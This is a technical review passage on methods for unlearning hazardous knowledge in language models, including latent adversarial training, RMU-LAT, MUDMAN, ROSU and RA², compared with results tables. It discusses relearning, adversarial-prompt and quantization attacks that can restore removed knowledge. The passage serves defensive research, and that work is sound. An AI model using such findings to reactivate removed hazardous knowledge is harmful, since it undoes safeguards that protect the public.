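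A repair changes the weights, which shifts the activations that a hazardous question produces. If the model already fails on that question under every shift up to a certain size, a repair that causes a smaller shift can't restore the answer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is meant to make the model fail in this way. This reasoning is the best argument for the plan, but it has a gap. A repair also changes the later layers that process the shifted activations, and LAT doesn't guarantee that the model will still fail after those changes.

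### One training step

Split the network at a chosen layer. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations that the lower layers produce from a prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid h)$ the probability that the upper layers then give to an answer $y$. With gradient ascent as the forget loss, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\kappa}\log\pi_\theta\big(y\mid h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

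The inner maximum is the disturbance $\delta$, no longer than $\kappa$, that makes the removed answer most likely. The outer minimum lowers the probability of that answer even with the disturbance in place. One training step works as follows:

1. The lower layers process a batch of forget text and produce the activations $h$.
2. With the weights fixed, the inner search repeats the update $\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\kappa\big(\delta+s\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h+\delta)\big)$ a set number of times. Here $s$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\kappa$ shortens $\delta$ to length $\kappa$ whenever it grows longer.
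3. With $\delta$ fixed, the outer update calculates how the weights should change to make the removed answer less likely.
4. It adds the gradient of the retain loss on a batch of benign text, which gets no disturbance, and changes the weights.

Every new batch gets its own $\delta$, and the finished model runs without one. For a small $\kappa$, the inner maximum is approximately

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)+\kappa\,\big\|\nabla_h\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)\big\|_2 .$$

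LAT therefore adds to ordinary unlearning a penalty that is large when small changes in the activations strongly affect the probability of the removed answer. The penalty concerns only that answer, but the easiest way to reduce it may be to make the upper layers respond poorly to the whole region of activation space around those activations. The retain term prevents this only if the benign training text produces activations in that region, which general Wikipedia text may rarely do.

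### What the first methods gained and lost

In earlier versions of LAT, the disturbance pushed the model away from correct behaviour in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced targeted LAT, in which the disturbance pushes the model towards a particular unwanted output. They combined targeted LAT with several existing methods, including RMU, and called that combination RMU-LAT. Its inner search disturbs the activations just before the layer that RMU works on, to make the hazardous text more likely. The outer step then trains the model to send even the disturbed activations to RMU's random vector. Because the two steps use different losses, RMU-LAT only approximates a true min-max problem.

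On Zephyr-7B, adding LAT to RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 28.4% to 24.4%. It also lowered scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval, a test made from standardised exams. Adding LAT to gradient ascent caused no such drop. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 37.4% to 26.9%, while the AGIEval score rose from 30.2% to 32.1%. Both AGIEval scores were well below the original model's 39.5%.

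Sheshadri and colleagues also measured how much knowledge returned in a brief relearning test. On average across both methods and both subjects, relearning without LAT closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model, compared with 59.9% with LAT. Biosecurity accuracy recovered to 50.3% for RMU and 43.0% for RMU-LAT, but with only three runs of each, the uncertainty is larger than the difference. The test used the removed material, so it is harsher than a repair with benign data and doesn't directly measure whether such a repair would be safe. Still, a model that regains more than half of its lost accuracy is far from the secure starting point the plan requires.

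The researchers saw a similar trade-off when they removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B. They scored the model's familiarity with the books from its answers to adversarial prompts. The score was 0.463 before unlearning, 0.066 after unlearning without LAT, and 0.034 with LAT. LAT also lowered MMLU from 45.6% to 43.9%. It added little forgetting because the method without LAT had already removed most of the familiarity. LAT was also hard to tune, and the results depended heavily on the dataset, the layers and the size of the disturbance.

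Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) developed a similar framework, latent adversarial unlearning, in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*. They had found that an automated attack could recover unlearned knowledge in 55.2% of questions without access to the unlearned model. They work on activations because any adversarial prompt must affect the model through them, so training against disturbed activations can cover prompts that nobody has thought of. For the same reason, it can also cover harmless prompts that happen to produce similar activations.

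Yuan and colleagues' framework includes adversarial versions of gradient ascent and NPO, named AdvGA and AdvNPO. In the version published in 2025, they report that these methods improved forgetting by more than 53.5% and had almost no effect on general capabilities, but reduced neighbouring knowledge by up to 11.6%. A developer who tested only general capabilities would have missed this loss.

### Waiting before the attack

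Early in unlearning, the weights change quickly and the gradients are large. An attack at this stage can make training unstable enough to ruin the model before it becomes robust. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, try to avoid this by delaying the attack. Their method, AGT-AO, starts with a warm-up of ordinary unlearning. After that, it runs the inner search only when

$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}\|_2<\tau,$$

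where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the complete training loss and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. Whenever the gradient is larger, training continues without a disturbance. The idea is to attack only where the loss is fairly flat. A small gradient is an imperfect sign of this, since the gradient is also small at the bottom of a steep valley. The method also includes a penalty on conflicts between the forget and retain gradients, so its results don't show how much the gating contributes.

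The table gives scores in percent. The first three columns come from removing cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, and "computer security" is the MMLU subject closest to the removed knowledge. The last two columns come from the Harry Potter half of MUSE and use a different model.

| Method | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Computer security | Knowledge of removed books | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
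| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 58.1 | 65 | 32 | 51 |
| Retrained reference | – | – | – | 21 | 52 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 45 | 3 | 28 |
| LAT | 26.4 | 55.9 | 46 | 1 | 24 |
| AGT-AO | 25.3 | 58.3 | 68 | 0 | 42 |

Plain LAT forgot slightly more than RMU and kept slightly less, except in computer security, where the two were level. AGT-AO appears to avoid this trade-off on WMDP. It forgot the most and lost nothing in the neighbouring subject, where RMU and LAT lost about 20 points. That gap is too large to be random error, but the comparison may be unequal. RMU's scores on cybersecurity and MMLU are identical to those published with WMDP for a model that had also lost its biosecurity knowledge, and removing one field should do less damage than removing two.

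On the books, AGT-AO kept far more benign knowledge than RMU or LAT, though it scored nine points below the original model. Its score of zero on the removed books is not clearly a success, because the reference model retrained without them scores 21. A model that never saw the books can therefore answer some of the questions, or at least produce overlapping wording, and AGT-AO removed that ability too.

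The same thing happened on TOFU. Li, Zhang and colleagues combine several measures of remaining knowledge into one ratio, which was 0.01 for AGT-AO, 0.05 for LAT and 0.29 for the retrained reference. They treat the lowest value as the best, although LAT's is closer to the reference. In TOFU's statistical comparison, where the reference has a logarithmic score of zero, AGT-AO came closer to it than LAT, with −9.43 against −12.50. AGT-AO also kept the original model's utility of 0.59, while LAT's fell to 0.41. None of these tests places removed-domain material before an unrelated benign question, so they could miss the kind of damage seen earlier with RMU.

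### Training on neighbours and attacks together

Zhong and colleagues give neighbouring knowledge its own training data instead of relying on a general retain set to protect it. For a model that should forget Harry Potter, for example, the spin-off series *Fantastic Beasts* would be a neighbouring topic. They train the model simultaneously to forget, to answer correctly on neighbouring topics and to resist adversarial openings. They prepare the adversarial openings before training, so the attack does not adapt as the model changes, unlike in LAT.

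When the training data for these goals came in different formats, the goals' gradients were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities of about 0.04 to 0.08. The researchers rewrote all the data as questions and answers, which aligned the gradients much more closely. They also added pairs of examples from either side of the boundary, such as a restricted cybersecurity question and an ordinary one about security principles.

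The model learns from a frozen teacher, which receives written instructions on how to treat each kind of question. The student sees only the question and must learn to respond as the teacher does. For each prediction, bidirectional logit distillation compares their raw scores (logits) on two sets of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i\in T_K}d\big(g_\theta^i,g_{\text{ref}}^i\big)+\alpha\sum_{j\in S_K}d\big(g_\theta^j,g_{\text{ref}}^j\big).$$

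Here $g_\theta^i$ and $g_{\text{ref}}^i$ are the student's and teacher's scores for token $i$, and $d$ is the smooth L1 distance, which grows linearly for large differences. $T_K$ contains the $K$ tokens the teacher scores highest, and $S_K$ the $K$ tokens the student scores highest. Suppose the teacher would begin a refusal with "Sorry" but the student would answer "Hermione". The sum over $T_K$ trains the student to score "Sorry" as the teacher does. If "Hermione" isn't among the teacher's top $K$ tokens, only the sum over $S_K$ corrects its high score.

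On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, the method removed most of the target knowledge without measurable damage to neighbouring knowledge. In the table, the scores for removed and general knowledge measure word overlap, and the other columns are percentages. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training on refusals and correct answers. NGDiff and MOLLM adjust conflicting gradients, while DUET distils from a teacher that receives all the instructions at once.

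| Method | Removed knowledge | General knowledge | Neighbouring topics | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 1.5 | 50.2 |
| NGDiff | 13.6 | 83.3 | 37.7 | 17.9 | 60.8 |
| MOLLM | 19.9 | 83.6 | 57.4 | 69.2 | 60.8 |
| DUET | 3.2 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 39.5 | 49.9 |
| Bidirectional distillation | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5 | 12.5 | 59.2 |

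The fine-tuned model resisted attacks best but lost much of its general knowledge, partly because it refused too often. The model trained with bidirectional distillation was less resistant but kept much more of that knowledge. The exact success rate of attacks against it is uncertain, because the paper gives 16.0% in its introduction and 12.5% elsewhere.

The bidirectional loss explains little of this result. When Zhong and colleagues replaced it with DUET's loss but kept the rest of their method, the model scored 57.6% on neighbouring topics and attack success stayed at 12.5%. DUET itself scored 26.8% on neighbouring topics, with attack success of 39.5%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the training data and the separate instructions for each goal, which fits the earlier evidence for retain data close to the removed content. The results also provide little evidence about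 reactivation, because the attacks change only the prompt, not the weights, and a student that has learned when to refuse may still have the knowledge.

### RMU-LAT near the removed content

Ling and colleagues compared RMU with RMU-LAT on benign questions whose prompts contain material from the removed field. The table gives averages over ten runs. All values are percentages except the cue gap, which is the extra shift in answer scores under a biosecurity label.

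| Test | Zephyr, original | Zephyr, RMU | Zephyr, RMU-LAT | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, RMU | Qwen3, RMU-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 28.6 | 30.6 | 76.2 | 36.3 | 31.9 |
| WMDP cyber | 44.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 24.3 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 72.9 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| Perturbed MMLU | 61.1 | 52.6 | 46.7 | 71.9 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU after a WMDP item | 55.9 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
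| Bio-MNCP, biosecurity label | 53.1 | 50.2 | 42.3 | 64.1 | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| Cue gap | 0.00 | 1.44 | 2.54 | 0.00 | 4.84 | 4.87 |

On Zephyr, RMU-LAT scored slightly higher than RMU on ordinary MMLU but 5 to 8 points lower on all three tests of accuracy near the removed content. On questions that follow a WMDP item, it did no better than guessing. On Qwen3-8B, adversarial training improved both forgetting and MMLU, and accuracy near the removed content was about equal or somewhat higher.

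The gaps on Zephyr are larger than the standard deviations between RMU runs, which are 1.4 to 2.3 points on these three tests. The variation between RMU-LAT runs is harder to judge because the published standard deviations for RMU-LAT are identical to those for JensUn in seven of eight columns, which looks like a copying error.

Written answers support the finding. After a WMDP item, overlap with the correct answer was 5.5 for RMU-LAT and 18.1 for RMU. The average log-probability of the complete correct answer was −95.4 for RMU-LAT, −14.7 for RMU and −11.0 for the original model. Multiple-choice accuracy shows this difference poorly because RMU already scores close to chance. In the chlorophyll example, RMU-LAT answers the plain question correctly, but after the biosecurity note it produces isolated letters and short words.

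Despite these losses, RMU-LAT did not improve ordinary forgetting on Zephyr. It scored about two points higher than RMU on both halves of WMDP, and still scored higher when a harmless MMLU question came first. Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, had found that RMU-LAT forgot more than RMU on the same model and scored lower on MMLU. The two groups evidently tuned the method for different trade-offs between forgetting and retaining benign knowledge, so neither result describes RMU-LAT in general.

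The results on MUSE don't show which tuning is typical. Ling and colleagues publish two sets of scores for the Harry Potter books. RMU-LAT's score for reproducing the removed text word for word is 18.1 in one and 94.7 in the other, compared with 99.8 before unlearning.

### Why the two models might differ

A plausible cause of the damage on Zephyr is that LAT enlarges the region of activations that the model treats as hazardous. RMU-LAT trains the model to send both the original activations and disturbed versions of them to the random vector. If a harmless question with a biosecurity term produces activations inside this larger region, the model may treat it as hazardous too. The higher cue gap on Zephyr fits this explanation. Stronger forgetting can't explain the damage, because RMU-LAT forgot slightly less than RMU on Zephyr.

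Ling and colleagues also tested their idea that the damage depends on where the activations end up. They trained two versions of their own method, one that pulled the activations on hazardous text towards those on benign text and one that pushed them away. The two versions forgot similar amounts, with biosecurity accuracies of 29.3% and 29.5%, and scored 56.6% and 57.1% on MMLU. When a WMDP item came before the MMLU question, the first version scored 43.0% and the second 24.0%. RMU-LAT's pattern on Zephyr closely resembles that of the second version. The resemblance is suggestive, but the paper's theoretical analysis covers RMU and not its adversarial variant.

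Neither explanation accounts for the Qwen3 results without a further assumption. Plain RMU may have been poorly tuned for Qwen3, since it lowered MMLU scores sharply and still left some biosecurity knowledge. The additional training in RMU-LAT may therefore have found a better solution on almost every measure. RMU may also have done so much damage near the removed content that a larger region made little difference, as the almost equal cue gaps suggest.

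The amount of adversarial pressure probably differed as well, since a disturbance of a given length is a larger relative change in a model with smaller activations. The training runs on Zephyr also processed more text per update. To separate these causes, researchers could vary $\kappa$ on both models while keeping WMDP accuracy fixed. If the larger region is the cause, accuracy on benign knowledge near the removed content should fall as $\kappa$ grows.

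### Training time

LAT is slow because every update of $\delta$ in the inner search needs another forward and backward pass through the upper layers. Ling and colleagues report that training on Zephyr took about 1.6 minutes with RMU and 16.5 minutes with RMU-LAT. On Qwen3, the times were about 1 and 11 minutes. In another of their measurements on Zephyr, RMU took 103 seconds and RMU-LAT took 2,261 seconds, 22 times as long. With the same batch size, text length and number of batches, RMU-LAT took 6.3 times as long. Peak memory rose much less in that comparison, from 36.5 to 41.1 GiB.

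For models of this size, even the slowest run took less than 40 minutes on a single processor. Tuning is likely to take more computing time than the final run, because a developer choosing the layers and the size of the disturbance has to repeat the slow training for each combination and test each result on benign prompts near the removed content.

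## Constraining the update so that it spares benign knowledge

Latent adversarial training relies on the retain term to protect benign knowledge by repairing damage after the forget term has caused it. The alternative is to prevent each training step from causing that damage.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, reason that long pretraining has brought a model's weights close to their best values, so any unnecessary change is likely to make something worse. Relearning what the change disrupted can take a great deal of compute. A retain set can repair only what it covers, and the repair can bring the removed content back, as it did in Ko and colleagues' experiment. If no step damages benign knowledge, the developer doesn't need to make repairs and avoids that risk.

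### What a forgetting step costs

Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the ordinary training loss on the forget set and the retain set, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between them. A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the two losses by about $g_f\cdot\delta$ and $g_r\cdot\delta$. Gradient ascent moves along $g_f$. A step of length $s$ in that direction therefore gives

$$\Delta L_f\approx s\,\|g_f\|,\qquad \Delta L_r\approx s\,\|g_r\|\cos\varphi .$$

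The cosine measures how much the two gradients overlap, which is one way to measure entanglement. If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, the step raises the forget loss by $s$, as intended, and the retain loss by $0.6s$.

To avoid this cost, a developer can remove from $g_f$ the part that points along $g_r$:

$$q=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r .$$

Because $q$ is perpendicular to $g_r$, a step along it leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. With unit gradients, the step $sq$ raises the forget loss by $s(1-\cos^2\varphi)$, which is $0.64s$ in the example. At a cosine of 0.95, the increase is only about $0.10s$, because little of the forget gradient remains after the subtraction.

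Some of this shortfall arises because $q$ is shorter than $g_f$. Rescaling the step back to length $s$ gives a forget gain of $s\sin\varphi$, and lengthening it further can match the original step's gain.

| Cosine | Retain loss added by the raw step | Forget gain after projection | Forget gain after stretching to length $s$ | Length needed to match the raw step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20s | 0.96s | 0.98s | 1.02s |
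| 0.60 | 0.60s | 0.64s | 0.80s | 1.25s |
| 0.95 | 0.95s | 0.10s | 0.31s | 3.20s |

Longer steps can also damage benign knowledge through the curvature of the loss, which the first-order estimate ignores and whose effect grows with the square of the step length. At a cosine of 0.95, matching the raw step's effect on forgetting can increase this damage about tenfold. Projection therefore works best where the two kinds of knowledge overlap little, which is also where the raw step does little harm.

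Projection also protects only the average loss on the retain examples. A step can leave that average unchanged while making the model worse at virology and better at football, so the earlier argument for using retain data close to the removed content also applies here.

### Keeping only the weight changes that agree

Disruption masking, which Sondej and colleagues introduced, applies a stricter rule to each weight separately. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss, which training lowers in order to forget. For weight $i$, the update uses

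$$g_i=\begin{cases}g_{u,i} & \text{if } g_{u,i}\text{ and } g_{r,i}\text{ have the same sign}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

After masking, every remaining weight change lowers both losses to a first approximation. Suppose a model has three weights, with an unlearning gradient of $(3,-2,1)$ and a retain gradient of $(1,2,-1)$. At learning rate $\alpha$, an ordinary unlearning step lowers the unlearning loss by $14\alpha$ and raises the retain loss by $2\alpha$. Projection lowers the unlearning loss by $13.3\alpha$ and leaves the retain loss unchanged. Masking keeps only the first weight's change, which lowers the unlearning loss by $9\alpha$ and the retain loss by $3\alpha$. In this example, masking gives up more forgetting than is necessary to preserve benign performance, but it also improves that performance slightly.

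The sign of the retain gradient can change between batches, especially when the gradient is close to zero, as it is for many weights in a well-trained model. Sondej and colleagues therefore take the signs from a running average of recent retain gradients.

Their full method, MUDMAN, combines masking with two other techniques. One is meta-learning, in which they train a copy of the model to relearn the forget set, calculate the unlearning gradient on the copy, and apply it to the main model. They suspect that ordinary unlearning only deactivates the responsible parts of the network, so later gradients can't reach them, and that relearning in the copy reactivates those parts so that training can continue to erase them. The other technique rescales the unlearning gradient, which shrinks late in training, to a constant length. MUDMAN also takes ordinary training steps on the retain data, so it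 doesn't rely only on preventing damage to benign knowledge.

The experiments used three small models: Pythia-14m, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. In one task, Sondej and colleagues removed the ability to write Python while retaining Wikipedia text. In the other, they removed knowledge of molecular biology and measured accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. An automated search ran hundreds of trials for each method. Each trial unlearned the content, fine-tuned the model on the forget data, and then measured how much remained lost. The search rejected any trial that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05 or, in the WMDP test, lowered the MMLU score by more than one point.

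Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method based on meta-learning, by 40%. They had simplified TAR to fit their setup by leaving out its first stage, which adds noise to the model's activations. Removing the mask from MUDMAN eliminated most of the advantage, while removing either of the other techniques made a difference in only some setups. All the trials had the same limit on damage to benign knowledge, so the mask probably helped by letting MUDMAN remove more of the targeted knowledge before reaching that limit.

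MUDMAN is the only method in this group whose developers tested it by relearning, and the test was severe because it used the removed material itself. But the search chose each method's settings for resistance to this same attack, so resistance to a different one could be lower. Sondej and colleagues did not try adversarial prompts, or fine-tuning on some of the removed facts to see whether others return.

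The evidence on benign knowledge is weaker. Sondej and colleagues left all biology and health questions out of their MMLU check. Those subjects are closest to the removed content, so the one-point limit does not show that the model kept ordinary knowledge of virology or medicine.

They also found that the results depend on which weights the method may change. Each layer of a language model contains a block called the MLP, in which the first matrix determines which neurons become active and the second passes on their output. Changing the second matrix damaged general performance a lot and contributed little to forgetting. Changing the first worked best, perhaps because it can switch a neuron off, after which further training can't easily reactivate it.

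### An adversary that may not touch the retain loss

ROSU (Retain-Orthogonal Surrogate Unlearning), introduced in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026), applies projection inside a min-max procedure. It builds on an earlier method, Unlearning-Aware Minimization (UAM), in which an adversary shifts the model's weights in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. This adversary increases forgetting, which is the opposite of what LAT's adversary does. Training then lowers the retain loss at the shifted point, so that the model keeps its benign performance despite the additional forgetting.

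In UAM, the adversary moves along $g_f$, so it also raises the retain loss whenever the two gradients overlap. Cai and colleagues found a positive overlap in every setting they measured. It was small when they removed a whole class of images and large when they removed random training images or TOFU's invented authors. ROSU allows only shifts at right angles to the retain gradient. One update has four steps:

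1. Calculate $g_f$ and $g_r$ on a batch of forget data and a batch of retain data, and form $q$ as above.
2. Shift the weights by $\delta=\rho\,q/\|q\|$, where $\rho$ is the allowed distance. This is the stretched form of the projected step.
3. Calculate the retain gradient at the shifted point, and correct it for the fact that the shift itself depends on the weights. Call the result $v$.
4. Return to the original weights $w$ and replace them with $w+\beta\delta-\eta v$.

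The term $\beta\delta$ causes the forgetting, and $-\eta v$ protects the retain data. Cai and colleagues prove that the shift changes the retain loss by at most $M\rho^2/2$ if the curvature of that loss never exceeds $M$ along the shift. The guarantee covers only the retain loss at one step, not other benign knowledge.

They tested ROSU on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Higher scores in the table are better. Privacy measures how closely the model resembles the retrained reference when an attacker tries to tell whether a text was in its training data. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

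| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| UAM | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| ROSU | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Compared with UAM, the new constraint raised utility from 0.57 to 0.82 at the same level of forgetting. But SimNPO forgot almost as much and kept nearly all of its utility without any projection. ROSU's combined score is higher because of privacy, so on these figures someone mainly concerned with preserving benign knowledge would choose SimNPO.

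On WMDP, ROSU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 28.9% in biosecurity and 24.6% in cybersecurity. The model then scored 57.0% on MMLU, compared with 56.4% after UAM and 56.6% after RMU, which both produced similar or slightly weaker forgetting. The published figures have no error ranges, and ROSU's lead of roughly half a point on MMLU is about as much as RMU's score can vary between runs. For this test, Cai and colleagues defined the retain loss as the distance between the current and original activations on benign text. That distance and its gradient are zero at the start, so at first the projection has nothing to remove.

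The clearest gains came from image classifiers. Cai and colleagues compared each unlearned network with a retrained one and added up the differences in accuracy on retained, removed and test images. When random images were removed from CIFAR-10, the total was 0.26 points for ROSU and 2.43 for UAM. Three methods that project only the final update scored between 2.05 and 6.47. On CIFAR-100, protecting the gradients of several individual retain images instead of their average reduced ROSU's total from 0.67 to between 0.18 and 0.48. This suggests that protecting only the average gradient allows some damage.

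An ablation weakens the case for prevention. Cai and colleagues ran ROSU's forgetting step $\beta\delta$ without the retain step. To first order, each forgetting step leaves the loss on the retain batch unchanged, but repeated steps destroyed the model's performance. Utility on TOFU fell to zero, MMLU fell to 25.5%, and, with a random forget set, accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 images fell to 1.4%. Smaller steps might have done less harm, but at these settings ROSU depended on continually repairing the model as it forgot. AGT-AO, which penalises conflicts between the forget and retain gradients, also keeps a retain term.

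Cai and colleagues did not test whether the removed content returns after fine-tuning or quantization. They also did not use prompts that mix removed and benign material.

### Choosing where the activations go

RA² (Retain-Anchored Attraction), from Ling and colleagues, controls where unlearning sends the activations on hazardous text. Instead of RMU's random target, it uses activations that benign text produces, which the later layers already know how to process. On Zephyr-7B it works as follows:

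1. **Retain anchors.** The model reads Wikipedia text, and the method collects the activations at layer 7 until it has slightly more than 5,000. It keeps 5,000 of them, spread as widely as possible, as anchors. During training, new batches of benign text keep updating the anchors.
2. **Attraction.** For each token of hazardous text, the method finds the three anchors whose direction is closest to that of the token's activation. Training then turns the activation towards them.
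3. **Retain consistency.** On benign text, training keeps the activations at layer 8 close to those of the original model.

Let $u$ be the layer-7 activation on a hazardous token, $r_j$ an anchor, and $N(u)$ the set of nearest anchors. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_a\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_{j\in N(u)}\alpha_j\big(1-\cos(u,r_j)\big)\Big]+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\big\|M_\theta^{(8)}(t)-M_0^{(8)}(t)\big\|_2^2\Big],$$

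where $M^{(8)}(t)$ is the layer-8 activation on a benign token $t$. The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1 and favour the closest anchors slightly. The model probably forgets because the activation loses the details that distinguished the hazardous passage from ordinary text.

Ling and colleagues support the design with a geometric argument. Near any hazardous token, they approximate the activations of benign text by a flat surface. If the target lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of this surface, an activation at distance $d$ from the surface that moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the target ends up at most $(1-\gamma)d+\gamma\epsilon$ from the surface. A random target has no such bound. The argument covers one small step with fixed anchors and does not show how much the model forgets.

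The next table compares RA² with RMU. All values are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Test | Zephyr, original | Zephyr, RMU | Zephyr, RA² | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, RMU | Qwen3, RA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 76.2 | 36.3 | 31.0 |
| WMDP cyber | 44.0 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 25.8 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 72.9 | 57.3 | 66.6 |
| Perturbed MMLU | 61.1 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 71.9 | 54.5 | 66.0 |
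| MMLU after a WMDP item | 55.9 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 50.6 |
| Bio-MNCP, biosecurity label | 53.1 | 50.2 | 56.7 | 64.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 |

On Zephyr, RA² roughly halves the drop in score that RMU causes on questions after a WMDP item, leaving a loss of 13.7 points. The two methods score almost the same on ordinary MMLU. On Qwen3, RA² scores more than nine points higher than RMU on ordinary MMLU, but its score on questions after a WMDP item is still 22.4 points below the original model's.

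Written answers improved too. On BLUR's combined queries, RA² reached 70% of the original model's overlap, compared with 54% for RMU. When the question about blood cells followed the biosecurity note, the RA² model correctly named red blood cells, though its answer included the garbled words "containtain" and "proteintein".

### How much the direction matters

Ling and colleagues tested several variants of RA² on Zephyr. One of them, the reversed variant described earlier, had far lower accuracy after a WMDP item.

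| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RA² | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Push away from the anchors | 29.5 | 57.1 | 24.0 |
| No retain consistency | 24.0 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Weaker retain consistency | 27.3 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| 512 anchors | 29.7 | 56.6 | 37.7 |
| Anchors never updated | 41.2 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Only one layer trained | 63.2 | 58.4 | 55.7 |

Attraction alone does not protect benign knowledge. Cutting the weight of the retain term from 260 to 80 removed most of the benefit after a WMDP item, and removing the term entirely ruined the model. The versions that score highest in the last column also unlearned the least, so they are not better methods.

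The strength of the attraction needs careful tuning. In a separate set of runs, reducing it by a third left biosecurity accuracy at 59.5%, so the model had forgotten very little. Increasing it by a third lowered biosecurity accuracy to 29.5%, but also lowered accuracy after a WMDP item to 32.6%. Pushing away gave 25% to 27% on this second measure at every strength tested. Attraction was therefore better throughout, but at the highest strength its advantage was about 7 points, compared with 19 in the main comparison.

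A less prominent result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Ling and colleagues group NPO with gradient ascent and RMU because it doesn't choose a destination for the activations. Yet when they tuned NPO to a WMDP average of 29.9%, close to RA²'s 29.4%, it scored 45.3% on MMLU questions after a WMDP item, compared with 41.8% for RA² in the matching run. NPO did worse on ordinary MMLU (54.2% against 56.6%) and on perturbed MMLU, so RA² is still better on most measures. But NPO, which has no anchors, did better on the test where RMU fails most badly, so the destination can't be the only thing that matters. Adding the anchors and retain consistency to NPO gave 49.1% after a WMDP item and 57.3% on MMLU, better than either method alone.

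Updating different weights might also improve these methods. RA² changes the second matrix of each MLP in a few layers, as ROSU does on WMDP. Sondej and colleagues found that changing this matrix did the most harm for the least forgetting, though with different models and losses. None of the three groups tested RA² or ROSU on the first matrix instead.

### Longer texts and the return of removed content

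On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, RMU-LAT preserved slightly more benign knowledge than RA². RMU-LAT scored 56.8 on the knowledge to keep and RA² scored 55.4, compared with 66.9 for the model before unlearning. Both methods left about the same knowledge of the removed books. In a second set of published results, RMU-LAT scored 60.2 and RA² scored 56.6, but RMU-LAT could still reproduce most of the removed text. On the news articles, RA² scored 49.0 on the knowledge to keep, down from 55.2 before unlearning, but its score on removed knowledge was 49.6, far above the retrained reference model's 32.3.

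MUSE also tests whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data. A score of zero means the attacker does no better against the model than against the retrained reference. The model scored −57.5 before unlearning the books and about −58 after RA², so by this measure the books were as detectable as before.

The checks for reactivation are incomplete. Rounding the weights to eight or four bits left biosecurity accuracy between 29.0% and 29.9% and raised cybersecurity accuracy by at most two points. Putting a harmless MMLU question before a WMDP question didn't restore the hazardous answers either. Ling and colleagues report no test of fine-tuning the model after RA², on either the removed material or benign data. Such a test is particularly important here because RA², like RMU, changes only a few layers, and the later layers may still contain much of the hazardous knowledge.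 A small change that restores the old activations at layer 7 could make that knowledge usable again.

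## The case that knowledge must be separated before unlearning

RA², ROSU and MUDMAN all start from a trained model and are meant to remove some knowledge without damaging related benign knowledge. If both kinds of knowledge depend on the same parts of the network, this may be impossible for any method. On this view, a developer has to separate the two during training.

An extreme case shows the logic. Suppose the gradient of the loss on a benign example $b$ is exactly $k$ times the gradient on a forget example $f$, with $k$ positive. Any small change $\delta$ in the weights then gives

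$$\Delta\ell_b\approx\nabla\ell_b\cdot\delta=k\,\nabla\ell_f\cdot\delta\approx k\,\Delta\ell_f .$$

Here, every small step $\delta$ that raises the forget loss also raises the benign loss. Better retain data, an adversary or a projection can only change which $\delta$ the training uses, and none of the available steps raises the forget loss alone. Similarly, if two prompts produce identical activations at some layer, no change to the layers above it can make the model fail on one prompt and still answer the other.

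Real examples usually overlap only in part, which makes forgetting harder but not impossible, as the projection example showed. Experiments can test this realistic version of the view, in which entanglement hinders forgetting without preventing it.

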